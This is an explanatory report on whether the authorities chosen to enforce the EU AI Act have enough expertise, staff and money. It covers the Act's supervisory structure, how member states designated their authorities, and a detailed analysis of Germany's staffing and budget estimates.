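# Do the agencies chosen to supervise AI have the expertise and resources to do it?

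## What does the AI Act ask of supervisors?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules start to apply in stages between 2025 and 2028. The Act grades AI systems by the harm they can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems may be sold if their makers meet a long list of duties. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as sensitive, such as hiring or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most other systems have only transparency duties or none.

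The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many systems. OpenAI, Google and Mistral make them. The most capable ones carry what the Act calls systemic risk, the possibility of large-scale harm, for example to public security or democratic processes. Providers of these models have extra duties, such as evaluating them and assessing their risks.

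### Who supervises what

Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model. It cites researchers who think national supervision still dominates, with a risk of uneven enforcement across countries.

Every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority. This body checks AI systems that are already on the market, and it can demand documents, order a company to fix or withdraw a system, and impose fines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, notes that the concept comes from EU product law. Similar authorities already remove unsafe toys from sale, and many of the powers the AI Act gives supervisors come from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance.

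Every member state also needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations, often private, that assess certain products before sale. Once approved, these organisations are called notified bodies. A country may choose one agency to be both its notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Each country must also name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact, the office that the public and the Commission deal with first.

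Which national authority is responsible depends on how the AI is used, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Financial supervisors cover AI that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their financial services. For AI in regulated products, the existing authority for that product is normally responsible. AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections falls to the data protection authority, which enforces the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), or to another body with equivalent guarantees of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate EU body, supervises the EU's own institutions.

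The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The AI omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, widened the office's remit. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, it now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a company's own model, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

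A board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel and a stakeholder forum support these enforcers, mainly through advice and coordination. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen, can obtain documents about an AI system, though since the omnibus their requests under the Act go through the market surveillance authority.

### One hiring tool, from self-check to fine

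Suppose a software company launches a tool in 2028 that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, the company is the provider and an employer who uses the tool is a deployer. The tool is high-risk, a category in which the Commission's overview includes CV-sorting software.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before launch. Article 43 sends most stand-alone high-risk systems through a procedure called internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (text from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale. It then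 draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking also found on electrical goods, and registers the tool in an EU database.

Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The notifying authority and its notified bodies therefore have no role in systems for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking. The market surveillance authority is the first outside body with the power to inspect the file on such a system, and by then the system is already in use.

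A rejected applicant now suspects that the tool marks down career breaks and so disadvantages women. Under *Article 85*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures. This duty is weak because Article 85 does not require the authority to investigate each complaint or reach a decision on it. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page nonetheless describes complaints from individuals as "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

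If the authority does investigate, Article 74 entitles it to full access to the tool's documentation and to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing, remotely if necessary. It can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". An authority that cannot test a system will therefore struggle to justify a request for the code.

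If the company built its tool on somebody else's general-purpose model, it may have little information about that model to hand over. Under Article 75, if the national authority has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever model information it considers relevant. If the company had developed the underlying model itself, the AI Office would be responsible for the case from the start. The national authority could only send a reasoned request through its single point of contact and wait up to four months to hear whether the AI Office intends to act.

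According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation itself, so an understaffed agency could spend two years evaluating the hiring tool without breaching the article's time limits.

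If the company does not comply, the authority provisionally bans the tool from its national market or withdraws it, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must also ensure appropriate restrictions, so one competent authority can get a tool off the market across the EU.

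The Act also has a simpler procedure for paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists formal breaches such as a missing CE marking, a missing declaration, no entry in the database or unavailable documentation. The authority tells the provider to correct the breach and can restrict or withdraw the system if the breach persists. An official with a checklist can find most of these breaches, but showing that a ranking model treats women's applications worse takes someone who can design and run a test. That difference in skill accounts for much of the worry about capacity.

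Article 99 caps the fine but leaves the detailed penalty rules to each member state. The ceilings below come from Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated law. For companies, the higher of the two figures normally applies.

| Breach | Article | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 99(3) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
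| Most duties of providers, deployers and other operators | 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breach by a provider of a general-purpose model | 101 | €15 million or 3% |

If the hiring company has a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine for breaching provider duties is €60 million. For small firms, the lower figure applies, and the omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition, for breaches of operators' duties and for misleading information. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million for the same breach. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. EU institutions face much lower maximums,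 which the law firm CMS gives as €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for everything else.

### What Article 70 requires

The AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires member states to provide their authorities with "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and the infrastructure to do their tasks effectively. The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available", and those staff must have in-depth expertise in seven subjects: how AI works, data and the computing behind it, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and laws.

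Few people have all seven kinds of knowledge, so in practice the list describes a team. The article sets no minimum number of staff, no budget figure and no formula linking resources to the size of the market. It is also unclear whether, in a country that spreads supervision over a dozen agencies, each agency needs all seven or whether they may share experts. The phrase "permanently available" suggests that an occasional consultancy contract would not be enough.

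Each member state must reassess its needs every year. It also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on its authorities' money and staff, "with an assessment of their adequacy", and must do so again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the board of member states, which can discuss them and make recommendations. This is a soft mechanism, because governments assess their own provision, other governments discuss the assessments, and Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name an authority. A case against a state that names one but gives it too little money or staff looks much harder to win, because the Commission would have to prove that the resources were not "adequate", and the law sets no figure for that.

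The same staff have other duties. Authorities must report to the Commission each year on banned practices and help the AI Office with inspections on their territory, and they may advise small companies on the rules. By 2 August 2027 every country must be running a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test new systems before selling them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities want a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority must act as the notified body and certify the system before use.

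The omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 that similarly entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the EU's annual budget negotiations still determine the amount. An accompanying recital, which explains the law but is not binding, calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise for the AI Office to do its enforcement work "within reasonable timeframes".

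### The timetable after the omnibus

The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, the EU's central rules on AI systems, and left most other dates unchanged. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the postponement, late technical standards and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities", the bodies that supervise AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
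|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; deadline for naming national authorities and for the first resource reports |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models; national authorities' powers under Article 74; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
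| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

At the end of 2026, the national authorities that have been set up have their investigative powers, but for now they can use them mainly on the bans and the transparency duties. The largest part of their work begins a year later, four months after the next resource reports are due on 2 August 2027.

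Article 111 will keep that work smaller than it looks. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the omnibus recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before that date can keep selling others of the same design. If the imaginary hiring company launched in November 2027 and never changed its design, none of the high-risk duties would apply to it. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early, and supervisors will at first have to establish when a system went on the market before they can say which rules apply to it. The bans apply to systems of any age, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

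### Legal power and capacity

The Act gives authorities strong powers on paper. They can demand training data, order a product off the market and impose fines in the tens of millions. These powers are separate from an agency's capacity, which is what it can do with the people, skills, money, equipment and information it has.

Staff are the easiest part to count, usually in posts, meaning full-time positions of roughly 1,600 working hours a year. The count can mislead, because a telecoms regulator with hundreds of employees may have two who work on AI. Those two need the right skills to do more than read the provider's documents. To test the hiring tool, someone has to know how to build matched sets of applications, run them through the system and tell a real disparity from chance variation. They also need computers and a secure test environment, which are modest requirements for a ranking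 tool but very large ones for a frontier model.

Authorities need money for all of this and for lawyers, since a company facing a €60 million fine will probably appeal. Their access to information depends partly on law and partly on the other components. Article 74 entitles an authority to the training data, but officials still have to know which files to ask for and notice when the provider has left something out.

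## Which authorities have the member states chosen?

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and most missed the deadline. The delay affects capacity, because an agency can hardly recruit AI specialists or ask its finance ministry for money before it knows it has been chosen.

### Late and incomplete

The Commission expected the delay. On 25 June 2025 Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department that contains the AI Office, signed a letter to all 27 governments, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025). In this "courtesy reminder", he asked for the names of the authorities, a report on their resources and the national rules on fines. Any government without a finished law had to list the remaining steps and any domestic political issues that might delay them.

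A month later, Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that 21 of the 27 member states had not yet submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authority. Pinto compared the plans of the other 14. Two of those plans lacked government backing, because a minor party had drafted the Bulgarian one and the German one dated from before the 2025 federal election.

In March 2026, Marcelin found that the European Commission's public list included single points of contact for 8 of the 27 member states. The Commission marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting final national adoption. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute rated nine countries as clear, meaning they had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. It rated 12 as partly clear, which covers anything from a bill in parliament to a minister's announcement.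 The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named no authority.

The two lists do not match well. The institute counts Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta as clear, but in spring 2026 the Commission's list had no contact point for any of them. The Commission lists a contact point for Latvia, while the institute knows only of a ministry report that recommends it. The Commission still marked Slovenia as "pending" months after the country's law took effect in November 2025. The official list evidently lags behind national law, so the institute's tracker is the better guide to which states have chosen their authorities.

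Governments were much quicker to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights. All 27 have done so, from a single body in Hungary and in Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. This was easier because these bodies already exist and have their own legal powers, whereas a market surveillance authority usually needs parliament to pass a new national law before it can inspect and fine anyone.

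Eight months after the deadline, the Commission still wrote on its page on market surveillance authorities that it "may" launch a formal infringement procedure. The omnibus gave the missing authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so the governments' delay helped give companies more time.

Germany had no authority to take complaints, so nobody there could effectively enforce the Act's bans, even though they had applied since February 2025. Sombetzki (2026) pointed this out in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, evidence to the German parliament from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch.

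### Germany and five others

Germany filled that gap on 29 July 2026, the day after its implementing law appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority unless the law names another body. The agency already regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. By the Future of Life Institute's criteria, Germany would be the tenth clear country.

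The other countries had got less far by the institute's June update, apart from Ireland:

- **Poland** is setting up a new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The lower house passed the law on 11 June 2026 and sent it to the upper house.
- **France** had a legislative proposal, under which existing regulators would take on AI and the directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control would coordinate them.
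- **The Netherlands** published draft legislation in April 2026, eight months after the deadline. It names ten supervisors.
- **Spain** founded a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU had even adopted the Act, but its choice of notifying authority was still only a draft.
- **Ireland** settled its structure in 2025 and planned to open a national AI Office by 2 August 2026, which would coordinate the other bodies and take over as single point of contact.

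Ireland's government announced in September 2025 that it was among the few member states fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). As evidence, it listed some 15 authorities. The list shows that Ireland had divided up the work, but not whether those bodies had staff to do it.

### Mostly telecoms regulators

The table groups the 27 countries by the type of body that leads, or is due to lead, market surveillance. It is based on the institute's entries, the Commission's list and the German law. Where several bodies share the work, the single point of contact counts as the lead.

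| Type of lead body | Designated | Proposed, announced or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms or digital infrastructure regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Digital agency | Denmark, Malta | Slovakia |
| Minister | Hungary, Ireland (until its AI Office takes over) | |
| New AI agency | | Poland, Spain (agency exists, final adoption pending) |
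| Consumer protection body | Latvia | France |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | |
| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |
| None known | | Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Twelve of the 27 member states have chosen, or seem likely to choose, a telecoms or digital infrastructure regulator. Pinto noted in 2025 that governments preferred existing institutions to new ones. An existing agency already has the offices, lawyers and inspection procedures that a new one would have to acquire. It also has a full workload, and its managers will have to divide their attention among AI, broadband and radio spectrum.

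Only Luxembourg plans to make its data protection authority the lead supervisor. In other member states, data protection authorities more often share the work. Malta's is a second market surveillance authority alongside the digital agency, Slovakia's would have a role in particular sectors under a draft law, and the Netherlands' would coordinate supervision jointly with the digital infrastructure inspectorate.

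### The Danish gap

Denmark's entry in the table needs a caveat because the sources appear to conflict. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish law in force since 2 August 2025 gave the Agency for Digital Government the central roles of approving the certifying organisations, coordinating market surveillance and acting as the contact point. The same law gave shares of market surveillance to the data protection authority and the body that administers the courts. But a year later, on 6 August, the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that the responsible ministry was still working on naming Denmark's supervisors. The previous government's bill on supervision had lapsed with the general election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

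Both accounts can be true. The 2025 law probably covers only the rules that applied at the time, mainly the bans, and the lapsed bill would have named supervisors for the rest. The newspaper's report is about the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, which began to apply four days before the report appeared.

The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, told the paper that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Confederation of Danish Industry argued that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and can fairly expect an authority that is able to advise them.

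A "clear" rating therefore means that a country has named its authorities, but it may indicate little about which rules they can enforce. If other countries legislated in stages, as Denmark seems to have done, fewer than nine or ten can enforce all the rules that now apply.

### One authority or fifteen

Cyprus has the simplest design. Its Commissioner of Communications approves the certifying organisations, supervises the market and acts as the contact point. Lithuania's design is almost as simple. A communications regulator supervises the market, and an innovation agency approves the certifying organisations.

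Ireland divides market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. It also has four notifying authorities, some of which are among those 15. Finland has also extended the remits of existing agencies, including the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency. A Latvian ministry report suggests 12 to 14 authorities.

The argument for spreading the work among existing agencies is that they know their sectors. A medicines agency already knows the companies that make medical software and has some idea of what goes wrong in a hospital. The German government adds an argument about costs in its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), because manufacturers would have to deal with two authorities for one machine if a new AI authority took over products that another already supervises.

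The case for concentrating supervision in one authority is that few people can test an AI system, and a country gets more out of them in one team. This argument is strongest for small countries. If a government has fifteen authorities but can hire only five people who know how to test a model, most of the authorities will have none. A single authority will also tend to interpret the law more consistently.

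The Act tends to spread supervision across many authorities, because by default it leaves regulated products and financial services with their existing supervisors. Counts of national authorities tend to understate this spread. Pinto, for example, left out product authorities that a national law does not name. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, takes its total from the EU's list of national market surveillance authorities for products. Most of those bodies will rarely see an AI system, so the total overstates how widely AI supervision is spread in practice. Still, an inspector of lifts or toys could one day have to judge a safety component that runs on machine learning.

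Germany calls its design a way of pooling expertise, yet the work ends up in many hands. Under the new law:

- A private company that ranks job applicants with AI answers to the Federal Network Agency.
- A bank that scores borrowers answers to the financial supervisor, BaFin. Its hiring tool probably goes back to the Network Agency, because hiring is not a financial service.
- A university or police force run by one of the 16 federal states answers to an authority that the state chooses.
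- A broadcaster that uses AI for journalism also answers to an authority under state law.

The states have a large share of the supervision. Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* that most of the Act's listed high-risk uses fall in fields the states normally administer, such as schools, universities and parts of immigration. Their paper, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin's response to an early draft of the law, warned that the constitution may not allow a federal agency to supervise state bodies. The final law deals with this objection by leaving supervision of those bodies to the states, but much of Germany's public-sector supervision therefore depends on 16 further decisions, one by each state.

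Two offices at the Network Agency are supposed to coordinate supervision. A central complaints office forwards each complaint to the right authority, so a rejected applicant does not have to work out which one that is. A coordination and competence centre helps other authorities with complex decisions and works towards a uniform reading of the law. The centre gives expert help on request, so a state authority that fails to notice a technical problem will not get help with it.

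Officials elsewhere also worry about coordination. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that they expect no quick solution, but hope the single points of contact and stronger coordination at EU level will help. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says its role as contact point is to link EU institutions, other countries' authorities and people in Slovenia. This helps cases reach the right authority, but it doesn't help an authority that has no staff who understand the AI system involved.

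Germany's mixture looks sensible in principle, since sector authorities keep their own expertise and can borrow any they lack from a central team. It will work only if that team has specialists to lend, which depends on its posts and budget.

### The argument over data protection authorities

Germany created a special chamber inside the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in policing, border control, courts and elections. The Act allows this as an alternative to a data protection authority. The German government gave three reasons for not choosing the federal data protection commissioner.

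The government's legal reason was that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, so they might interpret the Act differently from the Network Agency. It also expected disputes over which authority was responsible for what. Its practical reason was that it foresees a shortage of AI specialists, and several authorities would compete for them while each built up the same skills separately.

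Braun and colleagues reject the legal reason. They argue that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights as much as to create a uniform market, and that rights should come first when the police or an asylum office uses the system. They add that the commissioner already checks how companies handle data, which involves procedures and controls as well as abstract rights. Their argument seems right for these uses. Someone who examines a police facial recognition system needs to know when the police may process a face at all, and experience with machine safety is of limited help there.

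The staffing argument is better, but Germany's law weakens it. Product authorities, BaFin and the states will all need people who understand AI, and the bill provides for extra staff at several other federal bodies, including the data protection commissioner's office. Agencies will therefore compete for these people anyway, and moving one more task to the commissioner would have added to that competition.

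Data protection authorities still supervise AI when a government chooses another authority to enforce the Act. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, the European Data Protection Supervisor stressed that they keep all their powers wherever an AI system processes personal data, even if the system is not high-risk under the Act (Wiewiórowski, 2026). A federal police force that introduces facial recognition in Germany will therefore deal with both the chamber and the commissioner. The government wanted to spare companies and public bodies from dealing with two authorities, but it could not do so for systems that use personal data.

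Data protection authorities might not have supervised AI well. Many were already short of staff for their work under the GDPR, and adding AI supervision without more staff would have made the shortage worse.

### A data protection body that took the job

The EU's own institutions are a small test of the other choice, because the Act puts them under the supervision of the European Data Protection Supervisor. According to Wiewiórowski, many early commentators took this as a hint to national governments. The governments chose differently, he thinks mainly because they have a whole market to supervise.

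The supervisor polices the AI systems that EU institutions use, acts as the notified body that assesses certain biometric and emotion recognition systems for them, and remains their data protection authority. To keep these roles apart, it set up a separate AI unit with staff from other units and some new recruits, and it has considered changing its rules of procedure to govern how the two sides share information. Germany's government was therefore right that product supervision is a different job, but the supervisor built a new team rather than hand the work to another body.

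So far that team has mostly done preparatory work. It ran a voluntary survey of potentially high-risk systems, which found the most in security and justice and in employment, and it arranged study visits to Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency. Before the bans took effect in February 2025, it asked the institutions to check their own practices and stop any that were prohibited. The institutions reported no prohibited practices, but this is weak evidence of compliance because they were judging themselves and had little reason to report a breach.

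Wiewiórowski said the supervisor is running a pilot sandbox partly to find out whether it can offer a proper one "with its current technical and human capabilities". If a body that oversees a few dozen institutions needs to check this, a national regulator responsible for thousands of companies should probably check its own capacity too.

### How independent are they?

All authorities under the Act must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. This rule concerns how an authority behaves and does not clearly forbid a government department from serving as an authority. Hungary has made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. A minister with that title has an interest in Hungarian companies succeeding, and sits in a government that may use high-risk systems.

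Some other authorities have looser links to government. Ireland's enterprise minister is the contact point and a notifying authority, but 15 other bodies do the market surveillance. Spain's agency is autonomous, though it belongs to the digital ministry. France's proposed coordinator is part of the economy ministry. Such a body can work fairly, and closeness to a minister may help it get money. The risk comes when it has to act against another ministry or a company the government wants to protect.

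Supervisors of AI used in policing, borders, courts and elections must meet a higher standard, set by the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. Braun and colleagues explain that the directive requires a supervisor to have its own public annual budget and members with the necessary qualifications, above all in data protection. In its 2025 letter, the Commission asked governments to cite the national legal provisions that meet this standard. If Hungary's minister is also responsible for police AI, it is hard to see how the country meets it.

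Germany's chamber is harder to judge. By law, it acts in complete independence and takes no instructions, and Network Agency staff answer only to the chamber while they work for it. But its three members are the agency's president and two vice-presidents, and it draws on the agency's staff and funds. The article that sets up the chamber requires no particular qualifications of its members.

Sombetzki compared this with the data protection commissioner, whom parliament elects and who has a separate section in the federal budget. The government makes the final decision on who runs the Network Agency, and one of the agency's vice-presidents is responsible only for energy. The critics have the stronger argument on independence, because the commissioner's independence comes from how the office is filled and funded, while the chamber relies largely on a paragraph that declares it independent. It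 is for the courts to decide whether that paragraph satisfies EU law.

The chamber does not cover everything the German state does with AI. If the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's system breaks the Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. It may set a reasonable deadline, and if the two have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over the case. In its bill, the government justifies this exception for tax offices by citing tax secrecy and the constitution's rules on tax administration. Those are reasons to restrict who sees a taxpayer's file, but they hardly explain why the ministry should decide whether a system used by an authority it oversees is lawful.

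## How many people and how much money do the national authorities have?

Germany's coordination centre, which is supposed to lend AI expertise to other authorities, would have four posts. The government gave this figure in the bill for the law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, where it estimated how much working time each authority needs for its new tasks. The estimate is unusually detailed and covers seven federal bodies and the 16 federal states, but the authorities may have hired far fewer people than the government estimated they need.

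### From 129 posts to 43

There are two official estimates of what the Federal Network Agency, Germany's main market surveillance authority, needs. The first is in the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, an early draft of the law implementing the AI Act by the previous government's economy and justice ministries. The ministries thought the agency would need 99.7 specialist posts by 2027, plus 29.3 for support work such as personnel management and IT. It would have added the specialists as more of the Act came into force, with 27.9 in 2025, another 51.8 in 2026 and the last 20 in 2027.

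In March 2026 the current government estimated that the agency would need 33.2 specialist and 9.8 support posts. Its permanent team would therefore be only slightly larger than the one proposed in the earlier draft for 2025, when hardly any of the rules applied.

| Federal Network Agency | Early draft, for 2027 | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| Of these, in the highest civil service grade | 54 | 23 |
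| Support posts | 29.3 | 9.8 |
| Staff, workplaces and overheads, per year | €17.0 million | €6.2 million |
| Other running costs, per year | €1.4 million | €6.3 million |
| One-off costs | €2 million | €3 million |

The two figures cover mostly the same work. In both versions, the agency is the default supervisor, houses the independent chamber for policing and similar uses, and runs the coordination centre, the complaints office and a sandbox. It also approves real-world tests of high-risk systems.

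Its remit did shrink in one respect, because the bill leaves the federal states to supervise AI in the schools, universities and police forces they run. The early draft gave that task to the agency. The change could explain a large part of the difference, because many high-risk uses fall to the states. But the ministries gave only one total for all the agency's tasks, so it is impossible to calculate how many of the 66 lost specialist posts were for this task.

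Outside help may replace some of the lost staff. Total annual costs fell by only about a third, from €18.4 million to €12.5 million, because running costs other than staff more than quadrupled. The government explains in the bill that the coordination centre has to call in outside experts because the agency's own staff often have broad knowledge but don't specialise in particular fields of AI. It expects to need fewer of them once the agency has built up its own skills. But the €6.3 million also has to pay for IT systems, training and the sandbox, so it would pay for far fewer than 66 specialists.

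It is also odd that the new figure is almost exactly a third of the old one. (Support posts fell to a third too, but only because both estimates add support staff at a rate of 29.4%.) This may be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that somebody set a ceiling and the agency then divided the posts among its tasks. The agency had lost one large task, kept the others and gained a bigger budget for outside help, so a fresh calculation of each task would be unlikely to end up at one third. The share of specialists in the highest grade did rise from 54% to 69%, so the agency at least reconsidered what kind of people it wanted.

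Whatever the reason for the cut, the agency's work supervising private companies stayed much the same. Under the early draft, the Federal Network Agency would have supervised a firm that sells a hiring tool, as it does now.

### What the 43 posts would do

The government's cost table lists working time in minutes. The 1,708,800 minutes for market surveillance equal 28,480 hours, or 17.8 posts of 1,600 hours a year. The same conversion works for the agency's other tasks.

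| Task of the Federal Network Agency | Posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance, including the independent chamber | 17.8 |
| Complaints office | 5.8 |
| Approving tests of high-risk systems under real conditions | 5.8 |
| Coordination and competence centre | 4.0 |
| Sandbox | 3.3 |
| Information, training and other support for innovation | 1.9 |
| Single point of contact | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Notifying authority | 1.0 |

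These add up to 43.0 before rounding, the same as the 33.2 specialist and 9.8 support posts combined. The table must therefore include support staff, and not all of the 17.8 market surveillance posts are for supervisors. If the support posts are spread evenly over the tasks, market surveillance has 13.7 specialists. But the coordination centre and the notifying authority have 4.0 and 1.0 posts, all in the highest grade, which leaves no obvious room for support staff. If all the support posts are in market surveillance, it has only eight specialists. The true number is probably between eight and fourteen.

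If a full evaluation of one hiring tool takes three people two months, or about 800 hours, then 14 specialists working only on evaluations could evaluate 28 systems a year, and eight could evaluate 16. But the same people will also have to enforce the bans and the transparency duties and work for the chamber.

The complaints office, which passes many of its cases on to other authorities, would have more posts than the coordination centre. Fines would get 1.7 posts, which may be enough for routine cases. But two people would struggle with even one appeal by a large company facing a fine in the tens of millions, and would have to borrow lawyers from elsewhere in the agency.

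The 5.8 posts for approving tests matter because the German law uses an option in the AI Act under which a test counts as approved if the authority does not answer in time. If the agency has too few people to review test plans, companies can try out high-risk systems on the public without anyone at the agency having read the plan.

The government expects the agency to need €13.5 million a year from 2026 to 2028 and €12.5 million in 2029. The first three years are higher because the one-off €3 million for a new IT system is spread over them. Of the €6.3 million in other running costs, €4.1 million is for market surveillance, covering the IT system, training and networking, and €2.2 million is for the sandbox.

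The sandbox budget covers only the agency's regulatory advice to companies, not computers or data. The Bundesrat, the upper house that represents the federal states, objected that without technical infrastructure it would be considerably harder to develop, train and test systems in the sandbox. The federal government sent this opinion to the Bundestag with its own reply (Bundesregierung, 2026).

### The financial supervisor and the federal states

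The Federal Network Agency accounts for only about an eighth of the working time in the bill. The next table shows each body's total, converted in the same way. The costs exclude overheads and one-off spending, so the agency's figure is lower here than in its budget.

| Body | Main work under the law | Posts | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | Default supervisor, coordination | 43.0 | €10.3 million |
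| BaFin, the financial supervisor | AI in financial services | 19.9 | €2.1 million |
| Federal Office for Information Security | Expert reports, cybersecurity | 13.0 | €1.3 million |
| ZITiS, the IT office for security authorities | Advice on AI used in policing and security | 8.0 | €1.0 million |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | Passing on notices about unsafe systems | 5.0 | €0.4 million |
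| Federal data protection commissioner | Cooperation with the Network Agency | 4.6 | €0.5 million |
| Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency | Cooperation with supervisors | 2.5 | €0.2 million |
| The 16 federal states | AI in products, cooperation | 230.8 | €33.1 million |
| **Total** | | **326.8** | **€49.0 million** |

BaFin expects to spend 1,879,980 minutes a year on market surveillance, or 19.6 posts. That is more than the Federal Network Agency's 17.8, even though BaFin covers only financial services and the Network Agency is responsible for hiring, private education, the bans in most sectors and the chamber's police cases.

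BaFin may have made a more realistic estimate. It already inspects banks and insurers, so it has a better idea of how long it takes to review a company's documents, carry out an inspection and check that the company has corrected its mistakes. It also recovers costs from the firms it supervises, so it is under less pressure to keep the estimate low. If BaFin is right about its own sector, the Network Agency's figure looks much too small.

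The states have by far the largest share, with 275,360 hours of market surveillance, or 172.1 posts. These posts belong to authorities that already check machines, toys, lifts and similar products and would now also have to check the AI in them. Only 14% of the hours are in the highest grade, compared with 73% at the Network Agency and 99% at BaFin. That is about 24 highest-grade posts across all the states, or one and a half per state.

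The states would need another 54.8 posts just to cooperate with other authorities. They have to exchange findings and inspection reports with federal bodies, write official statements and set up new channels of communication. That is more than the Network Agency's entire AI staff, and most of these posts would be unnecessary if Germany had one supervisor instead of dividing the work among so many authorities.

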